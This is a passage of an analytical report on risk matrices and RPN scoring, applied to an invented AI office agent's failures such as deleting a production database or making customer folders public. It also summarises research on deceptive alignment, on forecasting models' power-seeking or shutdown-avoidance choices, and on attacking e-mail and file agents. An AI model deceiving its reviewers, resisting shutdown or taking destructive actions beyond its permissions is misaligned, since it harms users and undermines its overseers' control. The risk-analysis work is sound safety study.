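Cox found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. This test is demanding because a pair counts only if the matrix is certain to rank it correctly. If two failures have the same level, the matrix doesn't help a user rank them. If one is Medium and the other is Low or High, the ranking is probably right but not certain. On a three-level grid that follows Cox's rules, the order is certain only when one failure is High and the other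 is Low.

The share of failure pairs that a matrix is certain to rank correctly depends on how the failures are spread over the grid. Suppose that probability and severity are independent and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In the grid of thirds, five of the nine cells are Low and one is High, so the share of pairs with one Low and one High failure is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or 12 percent. On the five-by-five grid that Krisper prints, with 17 Low cells and three High ones, it is 16 percent. A grid that breaks weak consistency may rank even these pairs wrongly.

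Under the same assumptions, the grid of thirds ranks about 56 percent of pairs correctly, ties about 43 percent and puts about 1 percent in the wrong order. A team whose failures were spread this evenly would have much more trouble with ties than with reversals. Reversals become common when failures are spread unevenly in one particular way.

### Rare large failures and frequent small ones

The worst case for a matrix is a negative correlation between probability and severity, which means that the more severe failures are also the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, attribute to Cox an example in which the two always add up to the same number:

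probability = z − severity

His grid has two rows and two columns. Failures that are low on both axes are Low, those that are high on both are High, and the rest are Medium. The table uses z = 0.75 and puts the borders at 0.5.

| Severity | Probability | Risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
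| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

No Medium failure on this line has a risk above 0.125, and no Low failure has a risk below it. This happens because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is larger the closer they are to each other, and the two values are closer in the Low cell than in the Medium cells. The matrix therefore ranks every Low failure below smaller risks, whereas choosing at random would get about half of these comparisons right. The same reversal occurs for any z between 0.5 and 1.

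It isn't known whether real AI agents' failures follow this pattern. The office agent's failures do, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between severity and occurrence, but they are invented. The six published agent-scoring schemes can't settle the question because none of them measured how often failures occur in ordinary use.

Frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated in a mature product. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management makes the most serious hazards rarer. Before release, an agent's developer will probably have fixed any failure that was both frequent and severe, and testers tend not to record failures that are both rare and trivial. The failures left on the list are therefore mostly either frequent or severe, but not both.

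In an unfinished agent, serious failures may also be frequent. The audit agent that Boston and colleagues tested, for example, had a serious fault in every run. Wide permissions can also make failures both more common and more damaging. A team can check its own list by calculating the rank correlation between the severity and measured frequency of its findings.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on real data from 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies from Canadian reports covering 1987 to 1996 and assigned each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. The more severe infections were generally rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, but their matrix still ordered the levels correctly. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a risk of 90, while the largest risk in the low category was 3. But risks within the low category ranged from 0.003 to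 3, a thousandfold difference.

Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these points medium, although their risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were lower than that of a real infection in the low category. They concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical effect in this case. However, they tested only twelve infections, and none fell in the middle of the frequency range, where the generated points showed the error. Unlike Cox's example, the matrix also had logarithmic bands, which make severe reversals less likely.

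### Many small harms against one larger one

Another of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, doesn't depend on any special correlation. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, both leaks would arguably count as frequent. The one-ounce leak is negligible in severity, so its risk level is Medium, while the ten-pound leak is marginal or critical, so its level is High. But the small leaks add up to 840 ounces (5 × 24 × 7), or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

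The error comes from the top frequency band, which has no upper limit. Once a mishap counts as frequent, making it 800 times more frequent doesn't raise its level. The current grid has the same weakness, since a frequent negligible mishap is Medium and a frequent marginal one is Serious, however often each occurs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* advises that each axis span the full range of outcomes considered possible, which here would require more bands above "frequent".

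This error is especially likely with agents because they can repeat a small mistake thousands of times. Suppose the office agent will perform a million tasks over its life, and better controls have cut the share of public customer folders (F5) that go uncaught from 30 percent to 3 percent. The team should expect three uncaught cases, at a total cost of $3 million. Under MIL-STD-882E, that is a probable critical mishap, so its level is High. The agent will also make 90,000 uncaught file reformats (F2), at a total cost of $9 million. That failure is frequent but negligible, so its level is only Medium, even though it has three times the cost.

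The comparison assumes that harms add up. Small fuel leaks may evaporate before they reach a river, and a company may absorb 90,000 minor annoyances more easily than three public scandals. A team that believes this should increase the loss it assigns to the scandals. A grid that ignores repetitions above a certain number doesn't express that judgement, because it would treat nine million reformatted files the same as 90,000.

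### Rankings that change with the direction of the scores

Many matrices have a number in each cell, usually the likelihood score times the severity score. These matrices have the arithmetic problems of the risk priority number as well as those of the grid. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examined how the oil industry uses such scores. From 527 search results, they selected 30 papers that recommended risk matrices and demonstrated one. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a failure in the middle category could have a larger expected loss than failures in the top category.

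In 25 of the papers, a higher score meant a higher likelihood or a worse consequence. The other five used descending scores, in which 1 is the most likely or most severe. The choice looks harmless, but it can change the ranking. Thomas and colleagues showed this with three possible outcomes of losing fluid while drilling a well, rated on six-point scales:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss (midpoint) | Expected loss | Ascending score | Descending score |
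|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The same estimates put the blowout last with ascending scores, where the highest number has priority, and first with descending scores, where the lowest number has priority. The ascending scores also give exactly the opposite order to the expected losses, although that depends partly on the $50 million, which Thomas and colleagues chose as a midpoint for a category with no upper limit.

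Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would prevent this particular flaw. Reversing a six-point scale turns a score of a into 7 − a, which can change the order of the products. The sum of two reversed scores is 14 minus the original sum, so the order stays the same when the scores are added.

Thomas and colleagues also moved the borders between probability categories, keeping the lowest category at 1 percent or less and making each later border a fixed multiple of the one before. With ascending scores, the well-control problem ranked first when the multiple was 2.15, but severe fluid losses ranked first when it was 2.25. The only change that mattered for these two outcomes was one border's move from 9.9 to 11.4 percent, which lowered the well-control problem's likelihood score from 5 to 4.

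Swapping these two outcomes does little harm, because their expected losses are almost equal. The more serious error is that the blowout didn't rank first with either set of borders, even though its expected loss is about twice that of each of these two outcomes. A team can test its own matrix by shifting each border slightly and checking whether the top of the list changes.

### The case for keeping the matrix

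Cox recommended using risk matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", rather than abolishing them. In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023), a security risk consultant, stresses this point and argues that most critics have studied badly designed matrices in isolation. In his view, hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid, and multiplying the scores is a flaw that users can easily fix. He also says that competent users combine the matrix with other evidence, such as threat assessments and historical data, and evaluate the risks separately before allocating money.

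These objections are fair when applied to the two-by-two example, but less fair when applied to the other evidence. MIL-STD-882C was a real standard, and Thomas and colleagues took their matrices from papers that presented them as good practice. Talbot dismisses the drilling example because "blowout" is an event with many possible causes and consequences, not a well-defined risk. A more precise description might improve the estimates. But any three risks with the same probabilities and losses would get the same scores, and reversing the scores would still change their order.

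Talbot also recommends merging risks in long lists, since in his experience several hundred usually reduce to 30 to 50. This makes ties easier to handle, but merging unrelated agent failures can inflate their score, as it did with F1 and F2.

There is little evidence about whether matrices lead to better or worse decisions. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve risk management, though they accept that using one may be better than doing nothing because it gets people to discuss the risks. Talbot notes that many highly successful organisations use matrices, but unsuccessful ones may use them just as often, so this doesn't show that matrices contributed to the success.

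A stronger defence is that better categories greatly reduce the errors. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposes logarithmic axes, like the office agent's scales for severity and occurrence. Levine argues that they distinguish better between hazards whose risks differ widely. They also simplify the geometry, because the curves of equal risk become straight diagonal lines. The borders still cross these lines, but in a regular way.

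Suppose that every band on both axes covers a factor of ten, and the team numbers the bands in order and scores each cell by adding its two band numbers. All cells with the same score then cover the same hundredfold range of risk. Cells whose scores differ by one overlap by a factor of ten, so a failure can rank above another whose risk is up to ten times as large. Cells whose scores differ by two or more don't overlap, so their failures are always ranked correctly. If failures are spread evenly within each band on a logarithmic scale, two failures whose scores differ by one are ranked wrongly in one case out of 24.

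The table applies such a grid to the office agent, using the typical loss and the rate of uncaught failures. The lowest severity band starts at $100, and the lowest frequency band starts at one uncaught case in 100,000 tasks. For comparison, the table gives the MIL-STD-882E levels for an agent that performs 10,000 tasks over its life.

| Finding | Expected loss per task | Severity band + frequency band | MIL-STD-882E level |
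|---|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | $200 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Serious |
| F5: makes a customer folder public | $30 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Medium |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | $9 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Medium |
| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | $8 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Medium |
| F3: invites the wrong colleague | $0.60 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Medium |

The logarithmic grid orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and ties only F2 and F4, whose expected losses are nearly equal. MIL-STD-882E orders four pairs correctly and ties six. Neither ranks any pair wrongly, while the risk priority number ranks five wrongly. The example somewhat favors the logarithmic grid because all the invented losses are at the bottom of their bands. Real losses would vary within each band and cause some reversals.

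The limit of a factor of ten also applies only to bands with both an upper and a lower bound. An open-ended top category for severity removes the limit, which matters most for rare catastrophes. If the bottom category for likelihood is open-ended, Cox's argument about the bottom row applies again, because the cells in that row contain risks close to zero.

Cox also pointed out that a team can't decide how to spend its money from a correct ranking alone. The matrix leaves out the price of a repair and how much loss it would prevent. Over 10,000 tasks, F1 costs $2 million and F5 costs $300,000. If a complete repair costs $1.5 million for F1 and $10,000 for F5, each dollar spent saves about $1.33 on F1 and $30 on F5.

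A team can still use a matrix to sort failures roughly, without treating the levels as a ranking. As Thomas and colleagues explain, Cox meant the middle level mainly to separate the top from the bottom. A team could repair High failures first, set Low ones aside and estimate the expected loss of the rest. For the office agent, that estimate would separate the public customer folder from the wrong invitation. MIL-STD-882E rates these two failures the same, although one costs 50 times as much as the other.

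Setting aside failures rated Low is safe only if their risk is small. Primatech, a process safety firm, advises users to know the risk model behind their matrix and to assign its levels accordingly. A team can calculate the largest risk that fits in any Low cell and the smallest that fits in any High cell. If the largest Low risk is greater than the smallest High risk, the team needs to change the levels or the bands before it uses the matrix.

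## How do these scores treat rare catastrophic failures?

Risk matrices and RPNs usually rank rare catastrophes too low. The top severity category covers disasters of very different sizes, and in an RPN a low occurrence rating can offset a high severity rating. Occurrence is also hard to rate, because a few hundred test runs can't distinguish a failure that happens in one task in 1,000 from one that happens in one in a million.

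### Severity scales without an upper limit

The top category of most severity scales has no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the oil industry study by Thomas and colleagues, describes a matrix in which every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6. A $50 billion loss, about the size of BP's after the Macondo blowout, scores the same as a $21 million loss.

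On the drilling matrix discussed earlier, a $50 billion blowout with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would score 1 × 6 = 6, while severe fluid losses score 20. Yet the blowout's expected loss is $50 million, compared with $1.2 million for the fluid losses.

Scales that count casualties can have the same flaw. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization's sample severity table has no separate category for an accident that kills one or two people, so users have to put it in the same category as mass casualties.

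A team can extend its severity scale past 10, but the RPN will grow much more slowly than the loss. The office agent's severity formula would rate a $20 million loss 12 and a $50 billion loss 18. With F5's other ratings, the RPNs would be 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 and 18 × 2 × 3 = 108, so a loss 2,500 times as large would raise the RPN by only 50%. Writing the estimated loss next to every rating of 10 is simpler.

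Some schemes for advanced AI set a much higher top severity level. Touzet and colleagues describe one by Wisakanto and colleagues with six levels, from "marginal" to "globally catastrophic". Hardly anything could exceed the top level, but most failures of an office agent would probably cluster near the bottom.

### Why the rarest failures can't score above 100

A failure with an occurrence rating of 1 has an RPN of at most 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, even if its severity is 10 and nothing would catch it. A failure rated 5 on all three scales scores 125. A team that acts only on scores above 100 will therefore never act on a failure with the lowest occurrence rating, however much damage it could do. The team can also miss severe failures that are somewhat more frequent, because a failure with a severity of 10 scores 100 or less under 27 of the 100 possible combinations of occurrence and detection ratings.

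On the office agent's scales, the failure rated 10, 1 and 10 has an expected loss of about $100 per task, compared with $16 for the one rated 5, 5 and 5. The top severity rating has no upper limit, so the gap could be much wider. If the rare failure cost $1 billion, its expected loss would be about $32,000 per task, but its RPN would still be 100.

A low occurrence rating should lower a failure's priority. In the car industry's table, a failure rated 5 for occurrence happens at least 3,750 times as often as one rated 1. If the controls miss both equally often, the team should fix the common failure first unless the rare one does more than 3,750 times as much harm. A fatal brake failure probably is that much more harmful than a weak air conditioner, but the RPN can't reflect this because a severity of 10 counts only twice as much as a severity of 5.

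Touzet and colleagues' example of a criticality analysis has the same problem. It covers deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers and the model later takes harmful actions for its own ends. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and they expect an "extreme criticality score". But on ten-point scales, ratings of 10, 2 and 10 would give an RPN of only 200, less than the 216 of a failure rated 6 on every scale.

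Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve this. To catch every failure with a severity of 10, a team would have to act on any score of 10 or more, which includes 956 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings.

### What zero failures in n runs can show

These calculations take the occurrence rating as given, but for a rare failure the team may have seen no cases at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

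(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

Suppose the red team had no logs and gave the office agent 300 ordinary tasks, in which it never made a customer folder public (F5). The failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent, which gives an occurrence rating of 6 instead of 2. The table shows the resulting scores. The middle row uses an average estimate that assumes every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test.

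| Estimate of F5's rate | Rate per task | Occurrence | RPN | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 54 | $30 |
| Average estimate after 300 clean runs | 1 in 302 | 5 | 135 | About $1,000 |
| Upper limit after 300 clean runs | 1 in 100 | 6 | 162 | $3,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the RPN triples while the expected loss rises a hundredfold, and F5 moves from the lowest RPN of the five findings to the highest. A team that assigns an occurrence score of 2 because "it never happened in testing" is therefore making a strong claim. It would need 29,956 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

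Using the upper limit for every unseen failure would also be a mistake. Suppose the team lists 20 possible disasters, none of which occurred in the 300 runs. Giving each one a rate of 1 percent implies that up to 20 percent of tasks end in disaster, but the combined rate is probably below 1 percent because none of the 300 runs ended in one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against compounding pessimism in this way, and against comparing an upper limit for one risk with an ordinary estimate for another. The deleted database (F1) happens in one task in 1,000, so there is a 74 percent chance that it would not occur in 300 runs. If it didn't, the team would have the same upper limit for F1 and F5 and could not tell which was more common.

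The right failure rate for calculating expected loss is the average of the plausible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises using all the available information to set those weights, since upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later decisions. For example, if an earlier version of the agent had made a folder public once in 10,000 tasks, 300 runs without this failure would barely change the estimated rate.

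The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 runs were 25 variations on each of 12 tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 between variations of the same task, Kaur's correction would make them equivalent to about 88 independent runs and raise the upper limit to roughly 3.4 percent. If the tests never include the situation that triggers the failure, clean runs can't set an upper limit on how often it happens in real use, however many there are.

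More severe failures also require more evidence. Kaur describes a decision maker who thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or half that, and who considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That person needs 915 clean tests before release. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097.

Breaking a rare failure's rate into parts, as the team did for F5's original rating, can make it practical to estimate. There were 20 failures in the 100 runs where normal sharing had failed, which gives a 95 percent interval of 13 to 29 percent. The occurrence rating is 2 at both ends of that interval. If the logs accurately show how often sharing fails, those 100 well-chosen runs provide more evidence about this route to the failure than thousands of ordinary runs would. They provide no evidence about routes the testers didn't think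 of.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure. Replaying real conversations can detect rarer failures than most tests. Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003 percent for new kinds of misbehaviour, which by the rule of three corresponds to about 100,000 answers without a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution below that level.

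One way to estimate lower failure rates is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a given behaviour, including prompts that hadn't yet produced it. They extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how often a system prompt would lead to the bad choice were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

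Another approach is importance sampling, in which researchers alter the model so that it fails more often and then correct for the change:

estimated rate = average of (1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

For example, suppose the altered model gives 200 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each is 4,000 times as likely as from the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or one in 10,000. Testing the original model 500 times would usually produce no harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated rates of this size from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

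*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. It cites an agent deleting a production database as motivation, but tests the method on two small language models, where the estimates could be checked. With 128 samples per estimate, estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically off by a factor of about 16 or less. The method requires training an altered version of the model, which takes extra computing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure.

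An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is good for events this rare, but it would leave F5's expected loss anywhere from $3 to $300 per task, and its rank from fourth to first among the five findings.

Wording causes even larger differences. Angell and colleagues found that the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries. The worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised the rate to 19 percent. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to an agent's failure rate per task, and a team would need estimates for many prompts that resemble its users' requests.

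Angell's and Yang's methods also require access to the model's internal weights, which a company that rents a model doesn't have. Both teams, like Jones and colleagues, studied text rather than agents using real tools. For now, a team running an office agent will get more from measuring triggers and failure rates separately.

### Expected loss and ruin

Even with perfect estimates, expected loss may be the wrong measure for a catastrophe, because it treats a guaranteed loss of $90,000 the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $90 million. A company with $20 million in assets can absorb the $90,000, which is what the reformatted files (F2) cost over 10,000 tasks, but a $90 million loss would bankrupt it.

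Averages are a good guide when losses repeat and profits from good years can cover them, but a bankrupt company has no later years in which to recover. A 1 percent yearly chance of bankruptcy, which may look acceptable in any single year, becomes about 40 percent over 50 years. Deaths and leaks of private data are also irreversible, even if the company survives them.

A company that counts only its own losses will underrate such failures even more. It can't lose more than its $20 million, so its expected loss from the $90 million failure is $20,000. Customers and creditors bear the remaining $70 million, and a red team should include their losses in its estimate.

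A team that ranks failures by expected loss can in principle account for ruin by assigning it a larger loss, but the ranking then depends on a figure that nobody can measure, multiplied by a probability that nobody has measured well. Whether the team counts bankruptcy as ten times or 1,000 times its accounting cost could determine the whole ranking.

Banks have a partial answer in expected shortfall, which Touzet and colleagues describe. It is the average loss in the worst, say, 5 percent of cases. Value-at-risk, another measure banks use, is the loss that a bank has a 95 percent chance of not exceeding. Suppose a failure has a 3 percent chance of happening in a year and there are no other losses. The 95 percent value-at-risk is zero, whether the failure would cost $1 million or $1 billion. The expected shortfall is 3/5 of the loss, so $600,000 or $600 million. Expected shortfall therefore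 reflects the size of a rare disaster, while value-at-risk, much like an RPN cut-off, does not. However, calculating expected shortfall requires a good estimate of the disaster's probability.

### Limits on catastrophe

A company can limit the probability of ruin instead of assigning ruin a dollar value. Suppose one uncaught $1 million loss would ruin the company, and it accepts at most a 1 percent chance of that from each failure over 10,000 tasks. The chance of at least one uncaught case is now 86 percent for F1 and 26 percent for F5. The limit allows about one uncaught case per million tasks, so the company would have to reduce the rate of uncaught cases by a factor of 200 for F1 and 30 for F5. Confirming this with ordinary tasks would take about three million runs without an uncaught case.

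When testing can't confirm a limit, safety engineers often require the design to guarantee it. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Nuclear regulators require operators to show, under pessimistic assumptions, that a plant can withstand a set list of severe accidents. For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination and argue that the probability of the worst harms must be zero. They accept that nobody can yet prove this about current models, and they call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can verify.

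An office agent is an easier case because ordinary software can provide some of the guarantees. If the company removes the agent's permission to make folders public, it rules out F5 by that route without having to prove anything about the model. It still has to block other routes, such as copying the folder to a drive that is already public. Gutfraind and Bier recommend design measures like fail-safe states and barriers between users and sensitive data for situations like this, where a team can't list every possible failure or estimate its probability.

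A severity floor is a simpler rule, under which the team acts on any severe failure whatever its RPN. It suits rare failures because the team can apply it without knowing how often they occur, and it prevents an unsupported occurrence rating of 1 or 2 from putting a catastrophic failure at the bottom of the list.

The main objection is that almost anything an agent does could end in disaster if enough else goes wrong. A team that has to act on every such scenario may have no time left for the overwritten notes (F4), which do happen. Red-teaming adds to the problem because a determined search can find behaviour that, as Jones and colleagues note, is too rare ever to occur in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

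This is a good argument against a floor that covers every imaginable failure, but a weaker one against a floor for failures that testers have produced. Of the office agent's five findings, only F1 and F5 are severe enough to qualify. A team can require a complete scenario before it spends time on a disaster that nobody has produced. Touzet and colleagues say that a good scenario names the hazard, the conditions it needs, each step that follows, the safeguards that could stop it and the final harm. By that standard, a team would reject "the agent bankrupts the company" but accept "the agent deletes the database and then the only backup, because its login covers both".

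## Do different raters and readers reach the same ranking?

Different raters often rank the same failures differently. Cox pointed out that the inputs to a risk matrix depend on subjective judgement, so two careful people can put the same failure in different cells. Many readers also misjudge the risks they see on a matrix, and they can misunderstand a rating even when every rater agreed on it.

### Two hospital teams rate one process

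In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) directly tested whether raters agree. They had two teams from one English hospital trust carry out separate FMEAs of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl's doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010), gives the full data.

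Each team had seven members, including a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams used the same ten-point scales with written descriptions, and agreed on each score by discussion. They drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 possible failures. But only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the teams didn't give the same RPN to any of them.

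| Some of the shared failures | First team's RPN | Second team's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the test results | 168 | 280 |
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| Patient has no line for the drip | 16 | 240 |
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |

The second team generally gave higher scores, with a total RPN of 11,585 compared with the first team's 3,589. On the shared failures, the teams' severity and detection ratings differed significantly, while the difference in occurrence ratings fell just short of significance. Leaving out detection narrowed the gap between the totals but didn't close it.

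A team that scores every failure higher can still rank them in the same order, so the difference between the totals overstates the disagreement in ranking. The difference matters a great deal if the trust uses a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 168, the first team would have acted on three failures and the second on 34. If each team had instead acted on every failure above its own average, the numbers would have been 26 and 24.

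However, the teams also chose different failures under a relative cut-off, with none in common between their top fives. Across the 17 shared failures, the rank correlation between the two sets of RPNs is about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This comparison covers only one pair of teams, and their expertise differed. The first included a laboratory manager, while four of the second team's seven members were pharmacists.

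In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then checked the two analyses against other evidence. A researcher followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks and observed the same main steps the teams had mapped. But a senior doctor who reviewed the lists named failures both teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies. The trust's incident database held 22 relevant reports from three years. Nine described failures neither team had listed, and seven of those were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

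The scores didn't match the database either. The reports recorded minor harm or none, while the teams mostly rated the same failures 5 to 7 for severity. The teams also expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported them expected them to recur about once a year.

The teams may not have exaggerated, because hospital staff report few of their errors. In one study that Shebl and colleagues cite, voluntary reports captured only 1 percent of prescribing errors. Staff who reported errors also knew how each patient had fared, while the teams may have imagined the worst. The omitted doses are stronger evidence against the teams, because under-reporting can't explain why they overlooked a failure that people did report. A red team can similarly compare its findings with the agent's incident log.

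### Extreme ratings and vague words

Krisper notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. This can badly distort an RPN at the low end. If a rater gives the reformatted files (F2) a severity of 2 instead of the lowest, 1, the RPN doubles from 72 to 144, the same as for the overwritten notes (F4). Krisper suggests sometimes adding a level beyond the most extreme one, so that raters feel free to use the level that was previously last.

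Vague words cause a different kind of error, because raters can agree on the word and mean different things. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that intelligence analysts used "serious possibility" for odds from 20 to 80 percent. On the office agent's occurrence scale, that range covers only the ratings 9 and 10. Words for rare events can cause larger rating errors. "Unlikely, but possible" could describe a failure in one task out of 100 or one in 10,000, and the ratings for those rates are four points apart.

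Even descriptions that give frequencies can leave gaps between levels. In the car safety standard ISO 26262, one level of exposure to a hazardous situation means "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next means "once a month or more often" for an average driver. Krisper asks which level applies to a situation that arises six times a year. The choice can affect the required safety level, and he estimates that lowering a borderline case from the strictest safety level to the one below it halves the development effort.

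### How readers compare risks on a matrix

Sutherland and colleagues tested readers in two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in total. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions that required comparing them, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced the most. Each level of likelihood or impact was about five times the one before, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

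In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. Average scores ranged from 7.20 to 7.75 out of 18. Only the people who saw the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than those who saw the text, by about half a question.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. They also compared a separate key with explanations built into the axes or text.

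| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the largest difference. People who saw the geometric labels, 1 to 625, averaged 10.39 correct answers, and the others averaged 7.61. After adjusting for numeracy, the effect size (Cohen's f) was 0.41, which for groups of equal size means a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could almost read off the geometric labels. Without those questions, f was still 0.34.

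The choice between matrix and text mattered much less (f = 0.09). Every text version with geometric labels beat every matrix numbered 1 to 5. On a broader score that included easier questions, both matrices did better than text, but growing cells had no significant advantage over standard ones. People were slightly worse at reading off a risk's level when the labels were geometric (f = 0.06).

These results apply mainly to laypeople. Sutherland and colleagues recruited participants from an online panel matched to the UK population by age and sex, and only 359 of 1,260 people in the second experiment were familiar with risk matrices. Engineers who use them every week might do better. Even with geometric labels, the average participant answered only 58 percent of the questions correctly.

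A manager who sees severities of 9 and 3 for the office agent's failures may conclude that deleting the database (F1) is three times as bad as inviting the wrong colleague (F3), rather than 1,000 times as bad. Writing $1,000,000 and $1,000 beside the ratings would make the difference obvious, although the experiments tested multiples rather than dollar amounts.

### People and AI models as raters

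Few studies measure how well people agree on the severity of an AI agent's actions. Most published figures describe agreement between AI models, or between people who only judged whether a run was safe. The figures also use different statistics, and simple percentages can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

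In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, a model's severity scores and a human annotator's labels agreed in 86.8 percent of cases on whether a dialogue was harmful. But the model and the annotator both rated most dialogues harmful, so they would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was therefore only 0.33.

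In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested the agents most similar to the office agent. The study involved attacking agents that handled e-mail, calendars and files, then grading their worst action on seven levels. Level 0 is harmless, level 3 is an irreversible action that affects only the user, level 4 affects other people or shared data, level 5 grants someone access, and level 6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Three AI models and a program with fixed rules graded the same 188 runs.

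The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha works with any number of raters and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Each model gave exactly the same level as the program in 86 to 97 percent of runs.

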